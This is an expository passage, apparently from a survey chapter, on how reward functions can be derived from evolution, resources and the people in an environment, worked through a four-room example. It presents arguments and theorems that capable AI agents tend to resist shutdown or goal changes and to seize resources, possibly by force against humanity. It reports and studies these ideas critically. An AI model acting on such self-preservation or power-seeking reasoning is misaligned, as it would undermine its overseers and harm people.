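The best reward function punished thirst in a hungry agent, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness, and so did every other reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one. The best penalty was 0.04, and agents with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst spent too little time eating. A reward of zero for everything except being fed did very badly, probably because it gave the agent little reason to explore. The agent begins by valuing every action at about zero, so a small penalty for each hungry step makes it value the actions it has already tried less than those it hasn't.

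A second experiment produced something like play. Food was hidden in two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions nevertheless rewarded opening boxes. Agents with this reward practised on empty boxes and were ready when the food appeared, while agents with a fitness-based reward only then began to learn how to get it. This supports the view of curiosity as preparation, and its value was found through the search over reward functions rather than assumed by a designer.

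Trying every reward function works only for short lists. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead evolved small programs that compute rewards. In the hunger and thirst experiment, evolution found a reward function better than the best of the 3,240. It found a slightly better one when the programs could also use the agent's position. The "optimal" reward in these experiments is therefore only the best in the set that someone chose to search.

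### Rewards for limited agents

An agent can achieve higher fitness when its reward differs from its fitness, as a small case in the four rooms shows. Let fitness be 1 for each step that ends in the Dock, and let the agent look only one step ahead and choose at random between actions that seem equally good. If its reward equals its fitness, an agent in the Library finds no reward within one step and has an even chance of moving to the Hub on each step. Its expected discounted fitness is 4.5/0.55, or about 8.2. An extra reward of 0.5 for entering the Hub sends it there immediately and raises its fitness to 9, the maximum. An agent that looks two steps ahead gets 9 without the extra reward.

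Any extra reward between 0 and 1 has the same effect here, and these reward functions are not related by shaping and scaling. So even with the fitness function, environment and agent fixed, the optimal reward need not be unique.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea with a simulated bird that searched three dead-end corridors for worms. The designer's goal was the number of worms eaten. The alternative rewards added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current position. At each planning depth, the best reward did at least as well as the designer's goal, and in some cases it helped as much as planning at least two steps further ahead. At a depth of eight, enough to see a route to any worm, the advantage disappeared. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits never needs a reward different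 from the designer's goal.

Limits on what the bird could perceive had larger effects. In one experiment, the bird saw a worm only when both were in the same cell, and the benchmark was an agent that keeps track of where the worm might be. In another, a dark room on the shortest path covered two cells that the bird's sensors could not tell apart, and the benchmark was the best agent that avoids the dark room.

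| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps, hidden worm | Worms per 1,000 steps, dark room |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Designer's goal as reward | 0.009 | 13.8 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 | 89.5 |
| Benchmark | 115.3 | 90.3 |

In the hidden-worm experiment, the bird that pursued the designer's goal did far worse than one that acted at random. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to the novelty bonus as to eating. In the dark-room experiment, the best reward penalised the bird for being where its predictions kept failing, the opposite of a reward for surprise, and gave a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The bird with this reward therefore walked around the dark room, while the bird with the designer's goal kept going in and coming out on the same side.

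These experiments explain why evolved animals might have rewards for curiosity, thirst or play, but they don't derive a goal from the environment. In each one, the experimenters chose the fitness function, and the search converted it into a reward suited to a particular learner. If fitness counted steps in the Pit, the same method would produce a reward for seeking the Pit. If the conjecture of Sorg and colleagues is right, an ideal agent such as AIXI would gain nothing from this conversion, because it could use the fitness function itself as its reward.

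### Creatures that revise their own rewards

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried to avoid choosing a fitness function. Simulated creatures called Ents live in a small world with plants to eat, and a population survives only if its members eat and reproduce enough. Their reward has seven components, for eating, reproduction, pain and four kinds of tradable goods, each with its own coefficient. Under a method called RULE, a mother compares the reward she has collected from each component with an inherited expectation for her age. She passes on a higher coefficient for that component if she has collected more than expected, and a lower one if she has collected less. Only the coefficient for pain stays fixed.

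By itself, this rule would strengthen any habit a mother happened to have. It becomes adaptive because mothers whose habits lead to more offspring have more influence on the next generation's rewards.

Bailey tested the method with coins, which were useless but initially carried a reward of 0.3 each. The supply of coins rose steadily until collecting them left too little time for eating and reproduction. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out, including those that continued to learn and those whose bodies could evolve. Continued learning with a fixed reward only makes a population better at collecting coins. With RULE and no bodily evolution, 18 of 22 populations survived, and their average reward for a coin fell to about 0.03 or 0.04.

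When coins instead gave the Ents energy and helped them reproduce, the reward for coins rose to the maximum of 1, even in populations that had never seen coins and began with a reward close to 0. When coins were mildly poisonous and the supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived by losing interest in them. With a stronger poison, all 12 populations died before their rewards had changed enough.

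This is closer to a reward supplied by an environment than anything in the earlier experiments, because Bailey never specified what the population should achieve. But he found the starting coefficients by trial and error, fixed the penalty for pain and listed in advance what could become rewarding. He calls the components "somewhat arbitrary" and notes that RULE can't add new ones. For example, an Ent could not come to value shade, even if shade helped it survive.

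Bailey also warns against inferring a goal from the rewards that emerge. In his hypothetical example, the reward for eating rises to its maximum while the others fall. Eating so much might help the Ents mainly by starving a second species that competes with them for space, even though the rewards suggest that their goal is to eat as much as possible. The rewards would then show what the Ents pursue, but not why pursuing it keeps them alive.

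### What selection aims at

Singh and colleagues treat fitness as an objective that their search maximises, but natural selection has no objective. In biology, the fitness of a trait is roughly the number of surviving offspring its carriers leave, so it measures how strongly selection favours the trait. Traits that spread have high fitness by definition, whatever they do. For example, when soot darkened the trees of industrial England, dark peppered moths left more offspring than light ones, and when the air became cleaner, light moths left more. The fitness of each colour changed with the environment, but increasing fitness was not a goal of the moths or of selection.

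Selection can lower the average fitness of a population. A plant that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their share of the light. Once every plant has a trunk, none has this advantage, and all of them grow wood with energy that could have gone into seeds. A process that maximised average fitness would have kept the plants short.

Competition can also keep a population from settling on one reward. Suppose the Dock has food for 60 agents and the Library has food for 40, and each agent inherits a preference for one of the two rooms. If 80 agents go to the Dock, the other 20 eat better and leave more offspring, so Library-seekers become more common. The numbers stop changing at 60 Dock-seekers and 40 Library-seekers. Selection in this environment yields two reward functions in a definite ratio, and neither is right for every agent.

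Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use the difference between selecting and optimising to reply to the Three Dogmas paper of Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan. They describe evolution as applying a minimal criterion, which is to survive long enough to reproduce. An organism that meets it can have good eyesight, wings and an efficient metabolism even though evolution never combined these into a single score. Many different designs can pass, as the variety of flying animals shows. For the same reason, survival alone is too weak a test to single out a reward. If the Dock and the Library both have plenty of food and the Pit is deadly, every policy that doesn't take the Pit door from the Hub passes, and 54 of the 81 policies meet that condition.

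Neither an explicit fitness function nor a bare survival criterion easily yields a canonical reward. A fitness function can rank those 54 policies, but a designer has to choose it. A survival criterion needs no such choice within a living population, but many rewards are compatible with it. Which of them becomes common depends on chance, competition and the rewards the population started with. Where selection does favour one reward, this explains why agents have it but doesn't show that they should. Philosophers who make evolutionary debunking arguments go further and treat such an origin as a reason for doubt.

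Hamidi and Deacon don't think evolution is the whole explanation. Selection can only begin once there are things that maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain where such things come from. They trace rewards to the physical work an organism must do to stay alive, and argue that a theory of agency should start with the thermodynamics of the simplest living processes. They consider this starting point necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency. By this standard the Ents probably don't qualify as agents in their own right, since they stay alive only in the sense that a program keeps a number above a threshold.

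### Death and the zero point of reward

Whether a capable agent values its own survival depends on its reward function, even though evolved animals generally avoid death. Wyeth and Hutter show this with a choice between a safe action and a risky one. If the interaction ends at death, playing safe for a reward of 1 per step has a value of 1, while taking the risk for 2 per step has a value of 2/3.

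Subtracting 3 from every reward gives the safe action a reward of −2 and the risky one −1. Playing safe is then worth −2. The chance of receiving the first risky reward is 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, and the steps are weighted by the same fractions, so taking the risk is worth −1 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = −1/3. The agent should now take the risk. More generally, adding a constant c to every reward makes safety worth 1 + c and risk worth (2 + c)/3, so the agent prefers risk whenever c is below −1/2. At c = −0.6, both rewards are still positive, but the larger one outweighs the chance of death.

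The constant matters here, as it did for the slot machine that a player can quit, because the agent stops receiving it when the interaction ends. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that for an agent that maximises value, a chance that the interaction ends is equivalent to a chance of moving to a death state with a reward of 0 forever. The zero point of the reward scale therefore determines how good being dead is compared with being alive. The paper also studies agents whose rewards are all negative, which can be suicidal.

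In the four-room example, whether subtracting 3 from the original Dock reward in every room changes the agent's choice depends on whether the Pit counts as death. If the Pit is just another room, the agent in the Hub compares −20 for staying in the Dock with −30 for the Pit, and goes to the Dock as before. If entering the Pit ends the agent's life, the Pit is worth 0, so the agent goes there instead. The doors and the order of preference among the rooms where the agent is alive are the same in both cases.

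A designer could make survival valuable by giving the agent a reward of 1 for every step it is alive. The designer has still chosen this reward, and it leaves the agent with no preference between the Dock and the Library. An agent that seeks the Dock will usually protect itself without such a reward because it can't collect rewards there when it is dead, just as it may gather resources that serve its goal. It then values survival only as long as its future rewards are worth having.

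An agent that does want to survive must also judge which actions are dangerous, and its own history is misleading evidence. Suppose it considers it equally likely that a risky action is harmless and that the action kills half the time. After surviving ten attempts, it should be about 99.9% confident that the action is harmless. If the action really kills half the time, only one agent in 1,024 would survive that long, but the survivor would be just as confident, and its next attempt would be as dangerous as its first. Martin and colleagues similarly prove that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on its current course of action goes to zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still assign a high probability of death to courses of action it hasn't taken.

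## Rewards derived from the value of resources

Survival is useful for very different goals, and energy, tools, money and influence seem to be too. Someone who doesn't know what a general agent's goal ought to be could therefore reward it for acquiring resources that would help with nearly any goal. The agent would then have a resource bias, meaning a tendency to gain and keep such resources. Hutter's suggestion that a robot's reward should include its battery level is a modest version of this approach.

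The proposal rests on a factual claim, that some resources help with most goals, and on a decision to make those resources the goal. Most of the research concerns the factual claim. The researchers who developed it mainly saw resource bias as a danger in capable agents, not as something to build in.

### Instrumental convergence

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their current goals and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly prevented it. He called these tendencies basic AI drives. For example, a system whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips would predict fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it or changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom generalised this argument in his 2012 paper, which also put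 forward the orthogonality thesis. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Also in 2008, a blogger writing as Roko went further and treated such "universal instrumental values" as a guide to what is right. Marcello, a commenter in the debate that followed, objected that being useful for almost any goal does not make an action right, since destroying every agent with different goals would also be useful in this way. Another commenter recalled an earlier remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a subgoal gains no magical powers within a particular goal system by being useful in many others. For instance, a Dock-seeker has a reason to want the key only if the Dock is locked, however many other agents want keys. Roko did not propose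 these values as the goal of a powerful AI, because he thought that would be far too dangerous.

### A universe made of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into theorems. Their universe consists of n regions, each in some state sᵢ. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region and decides which of its resources to commit there. The resources determine which actions are available, and the actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Regions affect each other only through this shared pool. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions,

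U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

and only the final state counts. The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region.

Anything that makes more actions available can be a resource here, including energy, matter and technology. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that extracts new resources from a region without a permanent loss of resources. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually replace the energy used to make them.

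Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and let u be the highest total utility it can reach in the other regions without outside resources. Suppose also that a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan that achieves more than u in the other regions, and that this plan leaves free the resources the cheap lunch requires. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from region i. The result also holds if the agent cares slightly about region i, so that the region's state can change its utility by at most Δuᵢ, provided the plan achieves more than u + Δuᵢ.

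Their toy example is a universe of bits, divided into regions of m bits each. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has a weight of zero and the others start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy destroys all the bits in that region, or all but one. If the region has a positive weight, the agent sets its bits to 1 or destroys them, leaving at most a single 0. In both cases, anyone who lived in the region and preferred some other pattern of bits would lose it.

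These theorems follow almost immediately from the definitions, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. The agent acts in all regions at once and only the final state matters, so any delay from gathering resources makes no difference to it. In the four rooms, delay can lower the agent's return. Suppose the Dock is locked and the key is in the Library. A Dock-seeker that starts in the Hub has to fetch the key, and gets a return of 8.1 at γ = 0.9. A Pit-seeker could fetch it too, but this would reduce its return from 10 to 8.1, so it goes straight to the Pit.

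### POWER in the four rooms

Listing resources by name requires a judgement about what is useful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead measured how useful it is to be in a given state. They draw reward functions R from a probability distribution, calculate how well an agent could do from the state s under each of them, and take the average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

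Here V*_R is the highest expected return from s, including the reward at s. The formula subtracts that reward because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor in front converts the discounted sum into an average per step, so that POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

To apply this to the four rooms, suppose each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in the Pit can only collect the Pit's reward, which averages 1/2. When γ is close to 1, the few steps an agent takes to reach its destination hardly matter, so the Hub, the Dock and the Library offer the same choices. From any of them, the agent can settle in the best of the Dock, the Library and the Pit, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, or 36/48. The agent can also alternate between the Hub and a side room, which is worthwhile when the Hub's reward is high. This option raises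 the average by 1/48, to 37/48.

| Room | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 3/4 | 37/48, about 0.77 |
| Dock | 2/3 | 37/48, about 0.77 |
| Library | 2/3 | 37/48, about 0.77 |
| Pit | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the agent's reward is the POWER of the room it enters, its optimal behavior depends on the γ in the POWER formula. With γ near 0, only the next step counts, and the agent shuttles between the Hub and a side room. With γ near 1, every policy that stays out of the Pit is optimal. One-step and two-step empowerment gave the same two results.

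The Hub's POWER is at least as high as the Pit's for any discount factor and any reward distribution, not only a uniform one, because an agent in the Hub can enter the Pit on its next step and then collect everything that an agent already there would collect. Even if the agent is certain to be a Pit-seeker, both rooms have a POWER of 1.

When neither state's options include the other's, which state has more POWER can depend on the distribution over reward functions. Suppose a fourth door in the Hub leads to an annexe with two rooms. The agent can stay in either room or cross between them, but it can't leave the annexe. With independent uniform rewards, the annexe has a POWER of 2/3 and the Pit still has 1/2. If the agent is certain to be a Pit-seeker, the Pit has 1 and the annexe has 0.

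The uniform distribution depends on how the designer divides the world into states, so it is not a neutral way to settle this. Suppose the Pit has nine corners that the agent can move between, and the table lists them as one room. If the designer instead lists each corner as a separate state with its own random reward, the Pit's POWER rises to 9/10 for γ near 1, well above the annexe's, even though the building is the same. Giving simpler reward functions more weight, as in universal intelligence, would replace this choice with the choice of a universal machine.

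### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution, and they designed their main theorem to avoid relying on a single one. They compare a distribution with its permutations, which reassign the rewards among the states. They say a claim holds for "most" distributions if, for every starting distribution, at least as many of its permutations satisfy the claim as satisfy its opposite.

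The theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such an agent cares only about its long-run pattern, meaning the share of its time that it eventually spends in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach from its current state, and suppose that:

- exchanging some pairs of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D
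- no pattern in D or D′ has a state in common with any other reachable pattern that is uniquely best for some reward function.

Then for most distributions, optimal policies are at least as likely to end in D as in D′. If D also contains an extra pattern that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claim is false.

In the four rooms, let D′ contain only the pattern of staying in the Pit, and let D contain all the other patterns that the agent can reach from the Hub. Swapping the Dock and the Pit turns the pattern in D′ into staying in the Dock, which is in D. No patterns remain outside the two sets, so both conditions hold. For example, the theorem counts four permutations of the reward of 1 for a single room, one for each room. Entering the Pit is optimal for one of them, and staying out is optimal for the other three.

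With the independent uniform rewards used above, a large minority of reward functions (7/24, or about 29%) still make it optimal to enter the Pit and stay. This proportion falls when there are more alternatives. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single final screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

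The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments, and irregular randomness can make the first condition hard to satisfy. It also describes where an agent tends to end up, which may not be where it had the most POWER along the way. Turner and colleagues give an example in which moving to a state with higher POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so large gains under a few reward functions can raise it. An agent rewarded for POWER would still have a reason to make this detour.

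They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They observe that the permutations, which the theorem weights equally, are not equally likely in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### Power-seeking by default

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes how much follows from such results. Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom's thesis conflates the two. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because they value the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it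 to gather resources first.

One reply is that gathering resources would have only very small downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply depends on an assumption about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open.

Gallow then assumes that an agent's desires are a random sample. The values the agent assigns to the ways the world could turn out are independent, have the same mean, and are distributed symmetrically around it. In any choice between two actions, each is then equally likely to be the better one. With more options, the probabilities can differ, but in a choice among three actions with different possible outcomes, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

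Gallow finds three biases in such an agent. It tends to choose actions that leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to choose actions that give it more choices later. None of these is a bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, although they may coincide with one in particular cases. Gallow concludes that they support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

The disagreement is partly about what an agent can care about. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, whereas Gallow allows desires about anything, including which action the agent takes. A two-step version of the four rooms shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent in the Hub gives every sequence of rooms an independent random value between 0 and 1. It can choose five of these sequences with certainty, of which two start in the Dock, two in the Library and one in the Pit. Each of the five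 is equally likely to be the best, so the agent enters the Pit one time in five.

Now suppose the agent can also care which action it takes in the second step. The Pit's three actions then count as three different futures, like the Dock's, even though they all lead to the same place. The Library offers two certain futures and a gamble between two others. If each future has an independent random value, the agent enters the Pit in about 36% of cases, the Dock in 36% and the Library in 28%. The Pit is no longer at a disadvantage, and the agent chooses the Library less often because one of the actions there is a coin toss, as Gallow's bias against chance would suggest.

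Few designers would reward a robot for pressing one useless button instead of another, so the first calculation is probably closer to the goals of real agents. But that is a judgement about which goals agents are likely to have, and it can't be derived from the doors or the mathematics. Gallow likewise thinks that assessing the danger requires more empirical work and less speculation.

### Making a means into the goal

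Whether or not most agents would seek resources, a designer can make sure that one does by rewarding it for acquiring them. Weighing what money is good for against what it takes to get it stops most people from trying to become billionaires. The agent doesn't make this comparison, because acquiring resources is its goal.

Suppose the Dock is locked, and the Library gives the agent a new key for every step it spends there. A Dock-seeker takes one key and leaves. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each new key stays in the Library forever, collecting more keys than it could use, for a return of 10 at γ = 0.9. Bailey's simulated creatures had the same problem with useless coins.

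A limit on the reward would stop the hoarding. The designer could give the agent a reward of 1 for each step on which it holds at least one key, just as a set point limits the reward for food. But once the agent has its first key, every policy earns the same reward, so jumping into the Pit, where the key is useless, is as good as opening the Dock. The designer also has to decide how many keys are enough, which depends on what they are for.

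Rewarding POWER would avoid this mistake. A resource adds to an agent's POWER only through what it makes possible, so a key adds nothing if the agent can never leave the Pit. But POWER requires a distribution over reward functions, and choosing that distribution means deciding which goals count and how much.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a resource. A key to the Dock is useful to an agent that seeks the Dock but not to one that seeks the Pit. Gallow notes that power is useful by definition if it means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, but what counts as power then depends on those ends. Free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Defining power as having more options avoids this dependence, but more options are not always better, since choosing among them takes effort and other people may resent having fewer.

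Energy is a better candidate than keys or candles, because almost every physical process uses it. But a reward for several resources needs exchange rates between them, such as how much energy a unit of computing power is worth. An agent with a particular goal could work out these rates from its plans, but an agent whose only goal is to have resources has no such plans, so the designer has to supply the rates. Market prices might help, but they reflect what people want to do with the resources.

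A more basic difficulty with rewarding resources is that a sufficiently capable agent will acquire any that help with its goal without a separate reward, as the Dock-seeker fetches its key. If the agent has no other goal, the resources do not help it achieve anything. A reward for resources is easiest to defend for agents with limited foresight, which may not realise in time that they need a key. The reward then serves a goal that someone has already chosen, as do the novelty bonuses of Sorg and colleagues.

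### Competition for the same resources

A Dock-seeker and a Library-seeker can share the building because they want different rooms and the Dock-seeker needs the key only to open the door. If both instead get a reward for holding the only key, they must compete, since only one can hold it at a time. Replacing their different goals with the same resource goal creates this conflict.

Roko's critics also objected that two agents can both find resources useful and still disagree about how they should be distributed. If one agent wants to maximise pleasure and another wants to maximise suffering, each would prefer that agents who share its goal have more resources and its opponents fewer. Roko replied that he meant only that very many agents, each considered in isolation, would reach the same conclusion about what to do. The agents may still converge in that sense, but because they disagree about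 who should have the resources, their convergence no longer looks like a common standard.

In reply to Marcello's point about destroying all other agents, another participant noted that animals rarely wage war on their whole species, because they usually have more productive things to do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss similar arguments from authors who expect intelligent machines to trade and cooperate. In their model, an agent cooperates only as long as this yields more than taking the resources by force or other means. An agent much stronger than humanity might gain more by force. They also reject the idea that such an agent would leave people alone because there is plenty of energy elsewhere. Sunlight supplies roughly 10 million joules per day to each square metre of land, and the living matter on it holds about 100 million more. The agent would have reason to leave this energy untouched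 only if collecting it used more resources than it yielded, or if the agent cared about the people living there.

The model treats other agents as part of a region's behaviour and doesn't cover competition between equally powerful ones. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. Conflict over resources is easy to demonstrate with a single key, but its extent in a larger world depends on scarcity, how strong the agents are and what else they want.

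### Energy as a constraint

A designer can also make a resource matter without rewarding it. Belikov's proposed predator–prey experiment, which has no results yet, would do this with energy. Each agent stores energy up to a maximum, e_max. Every action uses some of it, and food or captured prey restores it:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − c(aₜ) + foodₜ, kept between 0 and e_max

where c is the cost of action aₜ. The energy level then affects what the agent's actions do:

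effective action = m(eₜ)aₜ + σ(eₜ)εₜ

When energy is low, the function m makes movements weaker and σ makes them less accurate, while ε is random noise. Belikov suggests, as one option, setting σ to −ln(e/e_max), up to some limit. An agent at full energy would then have no motor noise. At half its maximum energy, σ would be about 0.69, and if e_max is 1 and m equals the energy level, its intended movements would be half as strong.

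Eating gives no reward, so an agent rewarded for empowerment, for example, would have to learn to eat to keep control of its movements. Belikov plans to test whether agents with different combinations of intrinsic rewards maintain a stable energy level, even when the environment contains a controllable toy or a source of noise. The measurements would include the agents' average energy, the time they spend on toys, and how low their energy gets before they start moving steadily towards prey.

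An agent might chase prey because moving animals are surprising or easy to influence. To check this, Belikov would run the same agents in a setting where energy has no effect on their actions, and would also replace the moving prey with stationary food. If agents went for food only when low energy affected their movements, this would be good evidence that they had learned to value energy as a means. If they chased prey whether or not energy affected their actions, their behaviour could be explained without assuming that they valued energy.

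## Rewards derived from the people in the environment

A designer could compute most of the rewards discussed so far for an empty building. If people live there, the designer can also base a reward on the traces they leave of what they want, on measurable signals from their bodies and lives, or on how the agent's actions widen or narrow what they can do. Existing rewards have used each of these.

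### What people leave behind

Suppose Alice asks her household robot to go to a certain door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. She has lived in the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that the robot can infer from this that Alice was probably taking care not to break the vase, since few ways of moving around the room would have left it intact.

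Their algorithm describes each state by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·f(s). It also assumes that Alice chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always picks the best one when it is much better. For any weights θ, the robot can then calculate how likely Alice was to leave the world in the state s₀ that it finds:

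p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every past τ that ends in s₀

The robot searches for the weights that maximize this probability. In effect, it simulates all the pasts that could have produced the present and looks for the goals that would have made them likely.

In the four-room example, how much a robot learns from a single observation of Alice depends on where and when it finds her. Suppose she starts in the Hub and the robot finds her outside the Pit after ten steps. This would be certain if she were avoiding the Pit, but would have only a 27% chance if she were acting at random, because each visit to the Hub carries a one-in-three risk of falling in. A robot that initially considered the two explanations equally likely should now be 79% confident that she avoids the Pit. If it found her outside the Pit after 50 steps, it should be more than 99% confident. Finding her in the Pit after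 ten steps would be much weaker evidence that she went there on purpose, raising the robot's confidence only from 50% to 58%, because a random walker would be there 73% of the time.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against three alternatives. One followed the specified reward alone, another added a penalty for any change in the features, and the last added a penalty for making states harder to reach.

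| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost states | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples in a basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, reward mentions train | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, reward omits train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
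| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, the specified reward was zero everywhere, and the robot had to infer from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted more of them. Of all the tests, this one came closest to deriving a whole goal from the environment. In the last test, Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked into it. When the experimenters withheld Alice's starting position, the robot avoided the vase, because in some of the histories it then considered, she would have walked by it.

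The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been at work. If it assumes too long a period, it still learns what to avoid but starts to miss her tasks, because someone who has collected only two apples in 100 steps can't care much about apples.

These tests gave the robot the exact rules of its world and a list of relevant features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah et al., 2021) replaced both with learned models, and its agent reproduced a specific movement skill in a physics simulator from a single state sampled from an expert's behaviour. Even with perfect models, an algorithm that looks for the results of human effort would not infer that people want the air to contain oxygen, because they didn't put it there.

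The inferred reward also favours leaving things as they are. The robot assumes that Alice was working towards the state it found, so doing nothing, when that is an option, is often the best policy. To make the robot act, Shah and colleagues added the specified reward to the inferred one, with a weight λ that they tuned for each method. The two rewards can conflict, and the state of the room does not determine λ.

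### The reversed planner

All of this assumes that Alice usually picks the better action. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) examine what happens without this assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

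Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that produces Alice's policy π, because the planner can ignore R and always output π. An observer who knows Alice's behaviour perfectly may therefore still be unable to exclude any reward function.

This has practical consequences for a robot meant to help her. A policy's regret is the gap between its return and the best possible return. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. In the four rooms, with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest regret from the Hub is 20, so every policy has a regret of at least 10 under some reward function.

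The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is to prefer simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and argue that it doesn't help. Three useless pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does
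- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does.

Another pair is more troubling because it looks like a real theory of the person. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If Alice goes to the Dock and stays there, she may be a competent planner who likes the Dock, or she may hate it and always do what is worst for herself. Both theories predict the same behaviour in every building, so watching her elsewhere would not show which is true. Their descriptions differ in length by only two minus signs, but a robot that accepted the second theory would brick up the Dock to help her.

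These results require a programming language in which simple operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a function, take little code. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that in a suitably odd language the right pair could be the shortest. They also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the useless ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every such bias. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and their judgements of their own values can vary with the order of the questions. A pair that matches one set of judgements therefore contains information that the behaviour alone does not.

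### Could a better simplicity argument work?

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. In a 2019 reply, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Occam's razor may be sufficient after all. One reason it may be is that each useless pair includes the whole policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy.

Suppose Alice lives in a building with a million rooms and three doors in each. A table of her choice in every room takes about 1.6 million bits. If her choices come from a planner that takes 5,000 bits to describe and a reward function that takes 2,000, a program of roughly 7,000 bits can compute the same table. The shortest version of each useless pair may then consist of her real planner and real reward function plus some extra code. The real pair would then be about as simple as the useless ones, and a better measure of simplicity might rank it above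 them, for example by considering what the shortest program computes before it produces its output. Physicists can likewise describe a planet's motion with an empty law and a complete list of positions, but this hardly shows that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

The reply works for people only if the shortest description of human behaviour has parts recognisable as a planner and a set of goals. Whether it does is an open empirical question, and the long list of human biases gives some reason for doubt.

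The reply has more trouble with the reversed pair. If each extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, ten extra bits for the minus signs would make that pair about a thousand times less likely, which would be enough to favor the original. But adding the same minus signs to the reversed pair gives back the original, so which of the two is longer depends on the programming language. To make the reversed pair longer, someone has to choose a language in which seeking reward is more basic than avoiding it.

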